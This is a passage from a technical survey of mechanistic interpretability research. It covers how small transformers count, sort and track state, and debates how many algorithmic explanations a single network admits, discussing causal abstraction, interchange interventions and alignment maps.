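Behrens and colleagues proved that certain model sizes are enough for each strategy by writing out weights that solve the task perfectly. For a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, both constructions use embeddings of at least $T$ dimensions, so that every token can have a direction at right angles to the others. The relation-based construction then needs one MLP neuron, while the inventory-based construction needs $T$.

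The networks trained on sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, with five runs for each combination of embedding size $d$ and number of MLP neurons $p$. Some networks had ordinary attention, which compares tokens, and others had learned attention weights that did not depend on the input.

| Attention layer | Strategy in the construction | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Compares tokens, with a beginning-of-sequence token | Relation-based | At or near 100% once $d$ is above 32 |
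| Compares tokens, no such token, no softmax | Relation-based | Up to 100% with one neuron, 99% with 32 |
| Compares tokens, no such token, softmax | Inventory-based | 99.47% with $d = p = 32$, poor with one neuron |
| Same weights for every input, softmax | Inventory-based | 100% with $d = p = 64$ |

The softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, so if every token carried a shared marker, attention would return that marker at full strength whatever the count. The beginning-of-sequence token avoids this problem because the network doesn't have to count it, and its share of the attention changes with the number of matches. Without a softmax, the shared marker works, so the network doesn't need the extra token. RASP predicts that a one-layer, one-head network does need it, so the human program is misleading about what the task requires.

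Networks with a softmax and no extra token also can't count in general. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, point out that an average doesn't change when a sequence is repeated. Without information about position, such a network gives the same answers for B, A, B as for B, A, B, B, A, B, although every count has doubled. It can succeed in the experiments of Behrens and colleagues because every sequence has 10 tokens, so a token's share of the sequence determines its count.

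### What training found

To see whether training produces relation-based counting, Behrens and colleagues examined the most accurate of their networks with two MLP neurons. This network had a softmax and a beginning-of-sequence token, and it got 99.9% of the counts right. Each letter's attention to the beginning-of-sequence token varied with how often that letter occurred. The researchers then gave the MLP artificial mixtures of embeddings. Its count depended mostly on the beginning-of-sequence token's share of the mixture and very little on which letters made up the rest.

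The learned weights resembled the construction but did not match it. In the construction, equal tokens attend strongly to each other, which leaves less attention for the beginning-of-sequence token. Its share is 0.19 when the token being counted occurs once in ten tokens and 0.13 when it occurs five times. In the trained network, attention was low between equal tokens and high between different ones, so the beginning-of-sequence token's share should rise with the count instead of falling. An MLP can compute the count from the share in either case.

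The RASP program is roughly right for this network. The network compares tokens and summarises the result in one quantity, and the artificial mixtures show that the MLP uses that quantity. The program doesn't specify whether matches should increase or decrease attention, so the reversed weights don't contradict it. They would count against the specific weights that Behrens and colleagues wrote, if someone took those as the ground truth.

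The program is wrong for networks whose attention weights are the same for every input. Their attention layer can't compare tokens, so the MLP has to do it. In a trained network of this kind, each position gave a weight of about 0.16 to itself and 0.09 to each of the others, close to a plain average. The MLP's answer depended mainly on how much of the position's own letter was in the mixture, as inventory-based counting predicts. In some of these networks, information about the count seemed to be spread over several neurons instead of being held in one neuron per letter.

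A network with at least 32 embedding dimensions and 32 MLP neurons could use either strategy if its attention compares tokens and it has either a beginning-of-sequence token or no softmax. To find out which strategy such networks used, Behrens and colleagues examined the singular values of the MLP's first weight matrix, which measure how strongly it responds along independent directions. Networks that could only use an inventory had 32 large values, about one per token. Many of those that could use either strategy had one value much larger than the rest, as relation-based counting would suggest, but also a slight drop after the 32nd. They could not tell which strategy these networks used, or whether the networks combined both. Exchanging attention outputs between positions, as in the B, A, B example, might help answer this.

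### How large a counter has to be

Large language models have far more tokens than embedding dimensions, so their embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other. The overlaps add noise to every count. Some noise is harmless because counts are whole numbers, so the network's estimate only has to be closer to the correct count than to the ones next to it.

Behrens and colleagues calculated how far the embeddings could shrink for a vocabulary of 32 and sequences of 10, assuming the best arrangement of the vectors. Fixed attention with 32 neurons would need 29 dimensions, and relation-based counting with one neuron and no softmax would need 30. If attention compares tokens and the MLP also keeps an inventory, their formula gives 8 (the paper prints 7), and they built a working example with 12. A softmax helps much more because it can push the weight on non-matching tokens close to zero.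 With a beginning-of-sequence token and one neuron, $\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil + 2$ dimensions are enough, which is also 8. They also built a version with only 4 dimensions, but it needs extremely precise arithmetic, and training never found one.

Yehudai and colleagues studied how these limits grow in a similar task, counting how often the last token occurs. Their "Histogram" solution resembles inventory-based counting and requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Their "CountAttend" solution resembles relation-based counting. Its embedding size grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but its MLP width must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

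As in Tracr's sorting program, the MLP has to recover the count from its reciprocal. It is easy to tell 1/2 from 1/3, but 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only about 0.0001. The networks of Behrens and colleagues need only one neuron because they have a separate output for each possible count, so the output layer grows with the input length rather than the MLP.

Another limit applies whatever algorithm the network uses. Suppose two tokens, A and B, have almost the same embedding, and the network must count how often the last token of its input appears. If the last token is A, the correct answer is 101 when 100 copies of A come before it and 1 when 100 copies of B do. The network needs large weights to turn the tiny difference between the embeddings into a difference of 100 in the count. As the vocabulary grows and the number of dimensions stays fixed, some pair of embeddings must move closer together,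 so the weights must grow too.

Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. The paper's abstract describes a sharp drop in accuracy where the vocabulary size equals the number of dimensions, but the results section describes a steady decline that is slower in wider networks. More layers and heads delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Four language models from 2024, with between two and four billion parameters, also made larger errors on longer sequences, though these errors don't reveal which algorithm a model uses.

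Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed as soon as the test sequences were longer. The RASP program works at any length, so these networks had not learned its general form. They may still have implemented it at the lengths they were trained on. Transformers compiled by Tracr also have a maximum length.

### Sorting by finding the next number

For each number, the compiled sorting program counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the number's position. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a different method in a small trained transformer. Their network has one attention layer with two heads and no MLP. It reads ten different numbers between 0 and 50, then a separator, and then writes the sorted list one number at a time. With only three numbers, the full sequence could be 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8.

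The network chooses each number by finding the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. After writing 3, it attends most strongly to 5 and copies it, and after 5 it does the same with 8. Urdshals and Urdshals, building on an earlier analysis by Callum McDougall, inferred this from two tables they calculated from the weights. One shows how strongly each number attends to every other, and the values are highest for numbers slightly larger than itself. The other shows how attending to a number changes the scores of the possible answers, mostly by raising that number's own score.

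Counting would assign 8, 3 and 5 the positions 2, 0 and 1, but the trained network does not need these values. It also could not run the compiled program, which needs two attention layers with an MLP between them, because it has only one attention layer. The counting program is therefore an incorrect description of the network's steps.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the program was written for a network that places all the numbers at once, while the trained network can use what it has already written. A person writing a program for that format might well choose "write the smallest remaining number that is larger than the last one", and this rule describes the network well. One could distinguish the two methods without looking inside the network by giving it an inconsistent input. After 8, 3, 5, separator, 5, finding the next number would give 8, while placing numbers by count would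 give 5, which belongs in the second position. But the network was not trained on such inputs, so an odd answer would not refute either account.

The simpler description also has exceptions. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the attention table into nine regions, according to which head handles the current number and which handles the next. In the common regions, attention decreased as the candidates became larger, as the method requires. It increased in two other regions, one that never occurred in the training lists and one that accounted for 0.24% of cases. Average loss was 0.02 to 0.04 in the common regions and 0.30 to 0.62 in the rare regions that did occur, where the gap to the next number is large. The network finds the next number in cases that were common in training, and a faithful explanation would have to include the cases where it doesn't.

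### How two heads share the sorting

Networks that sort in this way can still divide the work between their heads differently. Urdshals and Urdshals describe three arrangements:

- In vocabulary-splitting, the heads take separate ranges of numbers, and each copies only the numbers in its own ranges.
- In copy-suppression, one head copies every number and the other lowers the score of whatever it attends to.
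- In one-head sorting, training shrinks one head's weights until they hardly matter.

The gaps between neighbouring numbers in the training lists largely determine which arrangement appears. Lists drawn at random had an average gap of 4.7 and produced vocabulary-splitting. When the researchers removed widely spaced lists until the average gap was 2.2, the same network began to split the vocabulary and then switched to copy-suppression. Among datasets with similar average gaps, the least varied led to one-head sorting, more varied ones to copy-suppression and the most varied to vocabulary-splitting.

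The gaps also affect how finely the heads split the vocabulary. Suppose the network has just written 10 and must choose between 12 and 15. If attention falls steadily across a head's range, the difference in attention between the two candidates is three times the slope. Distinguishing closely spaced numbers requires a steeper slope, which a narrower range allows. Networks trained on smaller gaps had heads with narrower ranges, and the slope multiplied by the average gap stayed close to 0.47 across datasets whose average gaps differed by more than a factor of ten.

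In the copy-suppression network, Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average. Accuracy didn't change, but the loss rose slightly, so the other head can sort by itself and the suppressing head makes the network's answers more confident. All three arrangements fit the description "find the next larger number and copy it", and they differ at what Marr called the implementation level. We can still learn something about errors from the arrangement, because the network trained on closely spaced lists had a much higher loss on widely spaced lists than the network trained on widely spaced lists had on closely spaced ones.

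Most of this evidence comes from reading weights. The researchers did not change the slopes to see whether sorting changed as predicted. They tried three random seeds for the main network, and the number of ranges varied by at most one between seeds. They expect that the network does more than their account describes.

### Tracking swaps

Three cards start in the order A, B, C. Move P swaps the first two cards, and move Q swaps the last two. To find the order after P, Q, P, Q, a person would probably apply the moves one by one, getting BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

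Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with 12 layers. A transformer that followed the human program one step per layer would need 100 layers.

They found evidence for two other algorithms. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements before applying them to the cards. P followed by Q moves the first card to the end. The second P and Q do the same, so all four together turn ABC into CAB. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements combined at a position, so seven layers are enough for 100.

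The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which takes only a few layers however long the sequence is. An even number of swaps, such as four, can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB. The network then uses a procedure like the associative algorithm to find the rest of the answer. In models trained on three objects, this procedure identified which of three clusters contained the answer, where each cluster had one even order and one odd order. If CAB and ACB share a cluster, that cluster and an even number of swaps together give CAB. The pairings differed between models.

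### How to tell the algorithms apart

Li and colleagues first worked out what their tests would show for each of four possible algorithms. One test was prefix patching, a form of interchange intervention. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changes the final answer, and ran the model on the result. At one layer, they then restored the original internal values for the first few positions and checked whether the original answer came back. As information about the first rearrangement moves to later positions, they have to restore more positions to recover that answer. Their other main test was a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the order of the objects, or its parity, from a layer's internal values.

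| Algorithm | Stretch that must be restored | Sequences whose final order a probe can read | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rearrangement per layer | Grows steadily with depth | Length grows steadily | No earlier than the order |
| Everything in a fixed number of layers | Becomes the whole sequence at one depth | All lengths at one depth | Early, for all lengths |
| Associative | Roughly doubles with each layer | Length roughly doubles with each layer | No earlier than the order |
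| Parity-associative | Doubles if the two answers have the same parity; otherwise the whole sequence after the early layers | Length roughly doubles with each layer | Early, for all lengths |

Every model described in detail matched one of the last two rows, with three objects and with five. The two tests also agreed, since every model that looked associative under patching also looked associative under probing. Attention patterns also supported this classification. In the parity-associative models, some early heads attended mainly to rearrangements that involve an odd number of swaps, which a network needs to count to find the parity. For three objects, the clearest such head did this at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative model exceeded 3.3%.

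This evidence counts against the human program more strongly than a probe alone could. Every model gives the order after each rearrangement, so its last layer contains all the intermediate orders that the program computes, with BAC at the first position, BCA at the second and so on. A researcher who probed only that layer would find the result of every step in the left-to-right calculation. But no later position reads the last layer, so replacing BCA there would change only the second answer. In the program, the same replacement would also change the third and fourth answers.

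The human program therefore describes the network's steps incorrectly, but it is correct at a coarser level, because it and the associative algorithm both combine all the rearrangements in order. The human program computes ((PQ)P)Q, and the associative algorithm computes (PQ)(PQ). These are equal because grouping the rearrangements differently doesn't change the result, as long as their order stays the same.

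It is less clear how accurate the new descriptions are. Li and colleagues stress that a network running one of these algorithms must show the corresponding pattern, but that the pattern doesn't prove the network is running the algorithm. The attention in associative models formed a tree, as expected, but with extra and crossing connections, which they suspect come from several overlapping trees. They also deliberately leave part of the parity-associative algorithm vague. Different models seem to represent the non-parity part of the answer in different ways, and the step that combines it with parity appears to be fragile. The name therefore describes a group of similar models more than a program specified fully enough to compile.

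### What decides which algorithm appears

Sometimes two models differed only in the order of their training examples, yet one learned the associative algorithm and the other learned the parity-associative one. Across many runs, architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which algorithm a model learned, and model size had little.

| Model and earlier training | Algorithm learned for three objects |
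|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or not | About half of each |
| Pythia, pretrained | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, not pretrained | Mostly parity-associative |
| Either, trained first to predict parity | Parity-associative |
| Either, trained first to predict the next token in documents with topics | Associative |
| Either, trained first to predict random tokens | No change from the usual proportions |

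The documents with topics were sequences of rearrangements in which certain rearrangements tended to occur together, as words do in texts on one subject. Training on parity was enough to switch pretrained Pythia models away from the associative algorithm, which they otherwise tended to learn. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them had no obvious effect. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

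For these comparisons, Li and colleagues sorted the models by their errors on sequences of different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the patching and probing on each one. The two kinds of model make different errors because they learn in different orders. Parity-associative models first learn the parity for all 100 positions and only then the order of the objects, while associative models learn both together. Beyond a certain length, a parity-associative model still gets the parity right but misplaces the objects. An associative model starts getting both wrong at the same length, which is usually greater.

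## Enumeration and proof: how many explanations one network admits

Li and colleagues warned that a network can show the pattern an algorithm predicts without running that algorithm. How much this matters depends on how many other algorithms would pass the same tests. Nobody can count them for a large model, but a computer can check every candidate of a given kind for a network with only a few neurons. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute simple logic functions and almost always found more than one valid explanation. Another group then proved that a widely used test accepts any algorithm for a task unless researchers restrict how they match the algorithm to the network.

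### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues divide interpretability methods by whether researchers start with a circuit or an algorithm. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers look for a circuit that performs the task without the rest of the network, then interpret its parts. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they propose an algorithm, then look for the neurons that hold its intermediate values.

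A circuit passes if it gives the same answers as the full network. If $S$ is the circuit, $g$ the network and $X$ the set of inputs, the circuit error is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}[S(x)=g(x)],$$

which is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. A perfect circuit has an error of zero. An interpretation of that circuit passes if it is consistent. This means that running a step of the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm's step.

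For the algorithm-first strategy, the test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which has to be 100% for every intermediate variable.

### Thousands of readings of one small network

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Every candidate explanation is a combination of logic gates that output 0 or 1.

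Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what was left, and found 85 perfect circuits. They then searched each of these, layer by layer, for every way to divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that would make the neuron a logic gate. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements of them among the neurons.

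An appendix on another XOR network shows where some of these interpretations come from. In one of that network's circuits, two neurons in the second hidden layer always have opposite values. The first is 1 when the inputs match, and the second is 1 when they differ. The output could therefore be the negation of the first neuron, a copy of the second, or the result of either of two gates that combine them. All four interpretations agree because the neurons never have the same value in an ordinary run. Changing the value of just one neuron would make the two equal and might distinguish the interpretations, but the consistency test involves no interventions.

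The choice of threshold for counting a neuron's activation as 1 rather than 0 adds more interpretations. One of these neurons computes NAND if the threshold is 0.777 and XOR if it is 0.987. The 45,543 interpretations are therefore partly due to a weak test, and a researcher who also intervened on the neurons could probably reject many of them.

### Two formulas that both pass

The algorithm-first test is stricter. For the network in the appendix, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and found that four had a perfect placement. Two of the four are

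$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B),$$
$$\lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". In words, the "either but not both" formula asks whether at least one input is 1 and not both are. The "neither both nor none" formula asks whether it is false that both are 1 or that neither is.

An even smaller network shows how both can pass. Suppose someone sets its weights by hand so that it has two hidden units,

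$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1),$$

and answers 1 when $h_1 - 2h_2$ is greater than 1/2. We can align $h_1$ with $A \lor B$ and $h_2$ with $A \land B$, then replace one unit at a time with its value on another input.

| Base input | Replacement | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | Network | Either but not both | Neither both nor none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $h_1$ from 1, 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 and not 0 = 1 | not (0 or 0) = 1 |
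| 1, 0 | $h_2$ from 1, 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 1 and not 1 = 0 | not (1 or 0) = 0 |
| 1, 1 | $h_2$ from 0, 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 | 1 and not 0 = 1 | not (0 or 0) = 1 |

Both formulas match the network on all 32 possible replacements. They must, because they differ only in whether they store a value or its negation, and an interchange intervention moves activations without labelling them. A programmer could turn one formula into the other by swapping the names 0 and 1 at two intermediate steps. The two formulas are hard to see as different algorithms in the way that the Clock and the Pizza might be.

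The other two passing formulas in the appendix add a redundant check that $A \lor B$ is true, and they also differ from each other only by negation. The four formulas have twelve placements in total. If we treat a value and its negation as the same step, two formulas and six placements remain. Méloux and colleagues write that their larger counts leave out trivial variations such as negated gates, but their list for this network includes them.

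The test also rejected 52 of the 56 formulas. In the hand-built network, it rejected $(A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B)$, which treats "only A" and "only B" as separate cases. Each hidden unit has the same value on input 1, 0 as on input 0, 1, so no replacement could make the network respond differently to the two cases.

### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of different widths and on other logic gates. The number of explanations grew quickly:

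| | Median with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Placements of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that included more than about 70% of the network's components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

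Most of these numbers count both different algorithms and different placements of the same algorithm within a network. In another comparison in the paper, which counts the two separately, the networks had an average of 2.7 algorithms, each with about 2.8 placements. A researcher who only wanted to know which steps a network follows would therefore have fewer candidates than the totals suggest, but usually still more than one.

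Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, but later changes were not significant. They had expected a network trained on more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare neurons for alternative explanations. We can't tell from this what happens in a language model, which has far more tasks to learn but also far more neurons.

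Other changes to training made less difference. Training until the error was very low reduced the number of algorithms modestly. Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but increased the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

To look beyond logic gates, the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard image dataset. Its early layers had up to 128 neurons, which made for too many possible circuits to enumerate, but its last layers had three each. They cut the network in two and found 3,209 valid circuits in the last part alone. Any valid circuit in the early part can be combined with any of these. The complete early part is itself a valid circuit, unless we require a circuit to leave something out, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

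The MNIST result concerns only circuits, which might all carry out the same steps. The logic networks are limited in a different way, because many gates can't be told apart with only four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large transformers might not have the problem, but argue that someone would then have to show why it disappears.

### What an unrestricted mapping allows

In these searches, a variable of the algorithm had to correspond to a group of neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so researchers usually first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then replace some of the coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation found by gradient descent, but the definition of causal abstraction does not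 require a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
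- In every layer, for each possible answer there are some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and compute what the algorithm would have computed. After a replacement, some set of activations makes the network produce the algorithm's new output, so the map can convert the new coordinates into those activations. The map is then like a lookup table with the algorithm written into it. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

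The hand-built XOR network violates the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. Its activations are identical for 1, 0 and 0, 1, so even an unrestricted map can't recover which input was 1, and the formula that separates the two cases still fails. Transformers rarely lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, with exact arithmetic, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct.

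### Perfect scores for untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, ending with reversible neural networks of several layers.

One of their tasks was hierarchical equality, which asks whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the IIA of an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair separately was close to perfect in every layer of a small trained network. With a rotation as the map, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, so a researcher using only rotations might have concluded that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

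The other main task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. If the two people are Kristi and Juana, and Kristi gives a mango to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA to pick the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but untrained models of every size had an IIA of 100%. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

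The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can't choose the right name, so the map must be supplying the missing computation. The 100% therefore describes the model and the map together, and is almost no evidence about the model alone.

Rotations followed the model's progress more closely, which makes them look more trustworthy. They still sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may add something that isn't in the model. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps here but say they cannot formally justify this intuition.

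A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low IIA on sentences with another set. It had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general distinction between ABAB and ABBA.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction in their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem and its consequence that, under those conditions and with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm for its task. They argue that implementing an algorithm is a minimal requirement, and that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

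Two circuits for hierarchical equality illustrate this. The pairwise circuit computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The direct circuit computes whether the left pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never computes whether the right pair matches, but an alignment map can recover this by comparing the two values the circuit does compute.

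Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't. The direct circuit stores 1 for the left pair and 0 for the answer. If we intervene as though the right pair matched, the map changes the stored answer to 1. The circuit then outputs 1, as the pairwise circuit would. Every such intervention works, so the direct circuit implements the pairwise one, even though most people would say the two solve the problem differently.

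Geiger and colleagues think this reluctance comes from what we expect of a good explanation. If we only wanted to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, the translated description would be as good as any. But we usually also want to predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can also tell "up" arrows from "down" arrows, we should expect success with arrows too. An explanation of a network can support this kind of prediction only if the network encodes the algorithm's variables in a form it uses itself, which a map fitted to the old inputs doesn't guarantee.

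The sentences with new names are good evidence for this view, because a map with excellent scores failed when the names changed. Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they describe the maps as so complex that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. That fits one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which starts by copying the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. But they learned maps with nearly perfect scores for the other algorithms on that task and for the names, so researchers can't rely on bad maps being too hard to find.

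The reply also leaves the choice of maps open. Geiger and colleagues see some reason to prefer linear maps, and report no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do have non-linear encodings, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. A researcher who allows every map will find variables that aren't there, but could miss a real one by allowing only rotations.

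### Many attention patterns for matching brackets

Researchers often try to read a network's algorithm from a single part of it, most commonly from a picture of its attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied whether this can work on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]".

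A person would write a program that puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the top bracket is always the one that has to be closed next. The natural counterpart in a transformer is a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen heads like this.

Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer needs much less. They assumed that its first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $s(x,q)$ be the score that determines how strongly the closing bracket $q$ attends to the bracket $x$. Under some further technical conditions, correct prediction at every length requires that

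$$s(\text{open},q_1)-s(\text{close},q_1)=s(\text{open},q_2)-s(\text{close},q_2)$$

for every matching pair and any two closing brackets $q_1$ and $q_2$. They call this the balance condition, and it allows the contributions of a matching pair to cancel out. Consider "(" followed by a thousand copies of "[]". The next closing bracket can still only be ")". If each pair left something behind, the remains of a thousand pairs would drown out the one bracket that matters.

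Uniform attention satisfies the condition, because all the scores are equal and both sides are zero. The head then averages over everything before it, so a plot of its attention would show no trace of a stack. In that average, matched pairs cancel and the unmatched brackets remain, and the MLP can pick out the one at the current depth. Wen and colleagues proved that such a transformer can handle bracket sequences of any length, and models they trained with fixed uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

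Ordinary training didn't favour the stack-like pattern either. The researchers trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points, and every model reached at least 97% accuracy on strings of the training length. They compared the models' attention patterns by summing the squared differences between them.

| Models compared | Average difference in attention |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with position information | 2.20 |
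| Ordinary training, without position information | 2.27 |
| Constrained first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The ordinary models differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do. Constraining the first layer removed most of this variation, at least for the encoding in this comparison. Other encodings and learning rates led to different patterns.

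These results concern variation across networks, and they don't show that 40 models had 40 algorithms. Two models can attend differently and compute the same intermediate values, much as the trained counting network reversed the attention weights of the written construction. The experiment does undermine inferring a model's algorithm from a picture of its attention. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for weights, that two transformers that compute different functions can be identical in any one weight matrix. They add that neither result contradicts research that traces whole circuits.

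### What to do about several explanations

Stricter tests can still leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. That would probably eliminate many of their circuits, which pass because nobody checks what the deleted parts were doing. Restricting alignment maps to rotations would block the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. But several algorithms for XOR passed even when they were aligned with groups of neurons, without any rotation. The network that added p, q and r in one step also fitted two programs, neither of which left anything out.

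Simplicity is another possible criterion for choosing between explanations, but it often fails to break ties. It has some support from learning theory, and Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. A simple algorithm that is wrong about one input might even be more useful than an exact one with a special exception for that input, because it shows what the network gets wrong. But in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they ask whether we should dismiss a completely different account because it needs one more node. The two XOR formulas have the same number of intermediate values in the same neurons, so counting these doesn't favor either formula. When the alignment map can vary too, we also have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers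 who trained classifiers to read information from activations faced this trade-off years earlier and never agreed on an answer.

Another proposal, which Méloux and colleagues take from neuroscience, is to combine many kinds of evidence and trust an explanation that holds up under all of them. This seems sensible for the circuit interpretations, since adding interventions to the consistency test could separate interpretations that looked equivalent. It can't separate explanations that make the same prediction under every test. So far it is more a research programme than a measured result, and these experiments don't show how many of the 45,543 interpretations it would rule out.

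Pragmatists would accept several explanations wherever they are equally good for prediction and control. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Pragmatists are surely right about the two XOR formulas, but their case is weaker when the explanations agree only on the cases someone has tried. The readings of the XOR circuit all give the right answers, but someone who wanted to change the output by editing one neuron would have to know whether the answer passes through that neuron. Pragmatists therefore need separate evidence that the explanations are equally good for prediction and control.

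This isn't enough for realists, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether anyone could ever identify a single explanation from the evidence. Doing so may depend on assumptions about networks that are too strong to hold in practice.

### Would a compiled network have rivals too?

There are good reasons to expect that a Tracr network would also admit several explanations. Méloux and colleagues found several even in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, so training isn't the cause. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues doesn't depend on where the weights came from either. A Tracr network has a finite list of inputs, solves its task by construction, and keeps the tokens and positions in its residual stream to the end, so different inputs always have different activations. If it also has room for a rival algorithm and can reach every answer from every layer, an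 unrestricted map would give that rival a perfect score.

With a compiled network, however, we know which part of the stream the compiler assigned to each variable, so we have a reason to reject such a map and require an explanation to use those parts. For a trained network, allowing only neurons, or only rotations, is an assumption about how the network stores information.

Knowing where the variables are still doesn't rule out every rival explanation. Suppose the person who built the small XOR network meant it to compute "either but not both", with $h_1$ representing "at least one" and $h_2$ representing "both". Another researcher proposes that the network counts the ones and checks whether the count is exactly 1. The two units together determine the count, since their values are 0 and 0 for no ones, 1 and 0 for one, and 2 and 1 for two. If we replace both units' values with those from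 another input, the network gives that input's answer, as the counting program predicts, so counting scores 100%, the same as the builder's formula.

One could measure this directly by compiling each of the 56 XOR formulas and running the same searches on the resulting networks as on the trained ones. If the compiled networks had far fewer explanations, their neat layout would be part of the reason interpretability methods succeed on them. If they had about as many, comparing a method's answer with the source program would sometimes penalise a description that passes every intervention.

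## Addition in pretrained language models: two readings of similar models

Unlike a network trained only on XOR or modular addition, a pretrained language model learns addition while learning to predict text. Two research groups examined how such models add. One concluded that the models use no single algorithm, and the other that they use a form of the Clock. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, open models from 2021 and 2023, and each also studied a version of Meta's Llama 3.

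### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that covered the four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. To find the parts that matter, they used interchange interventions, replacing the activation of a single attention head or MLP layer on one prompt with its activation on another, and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

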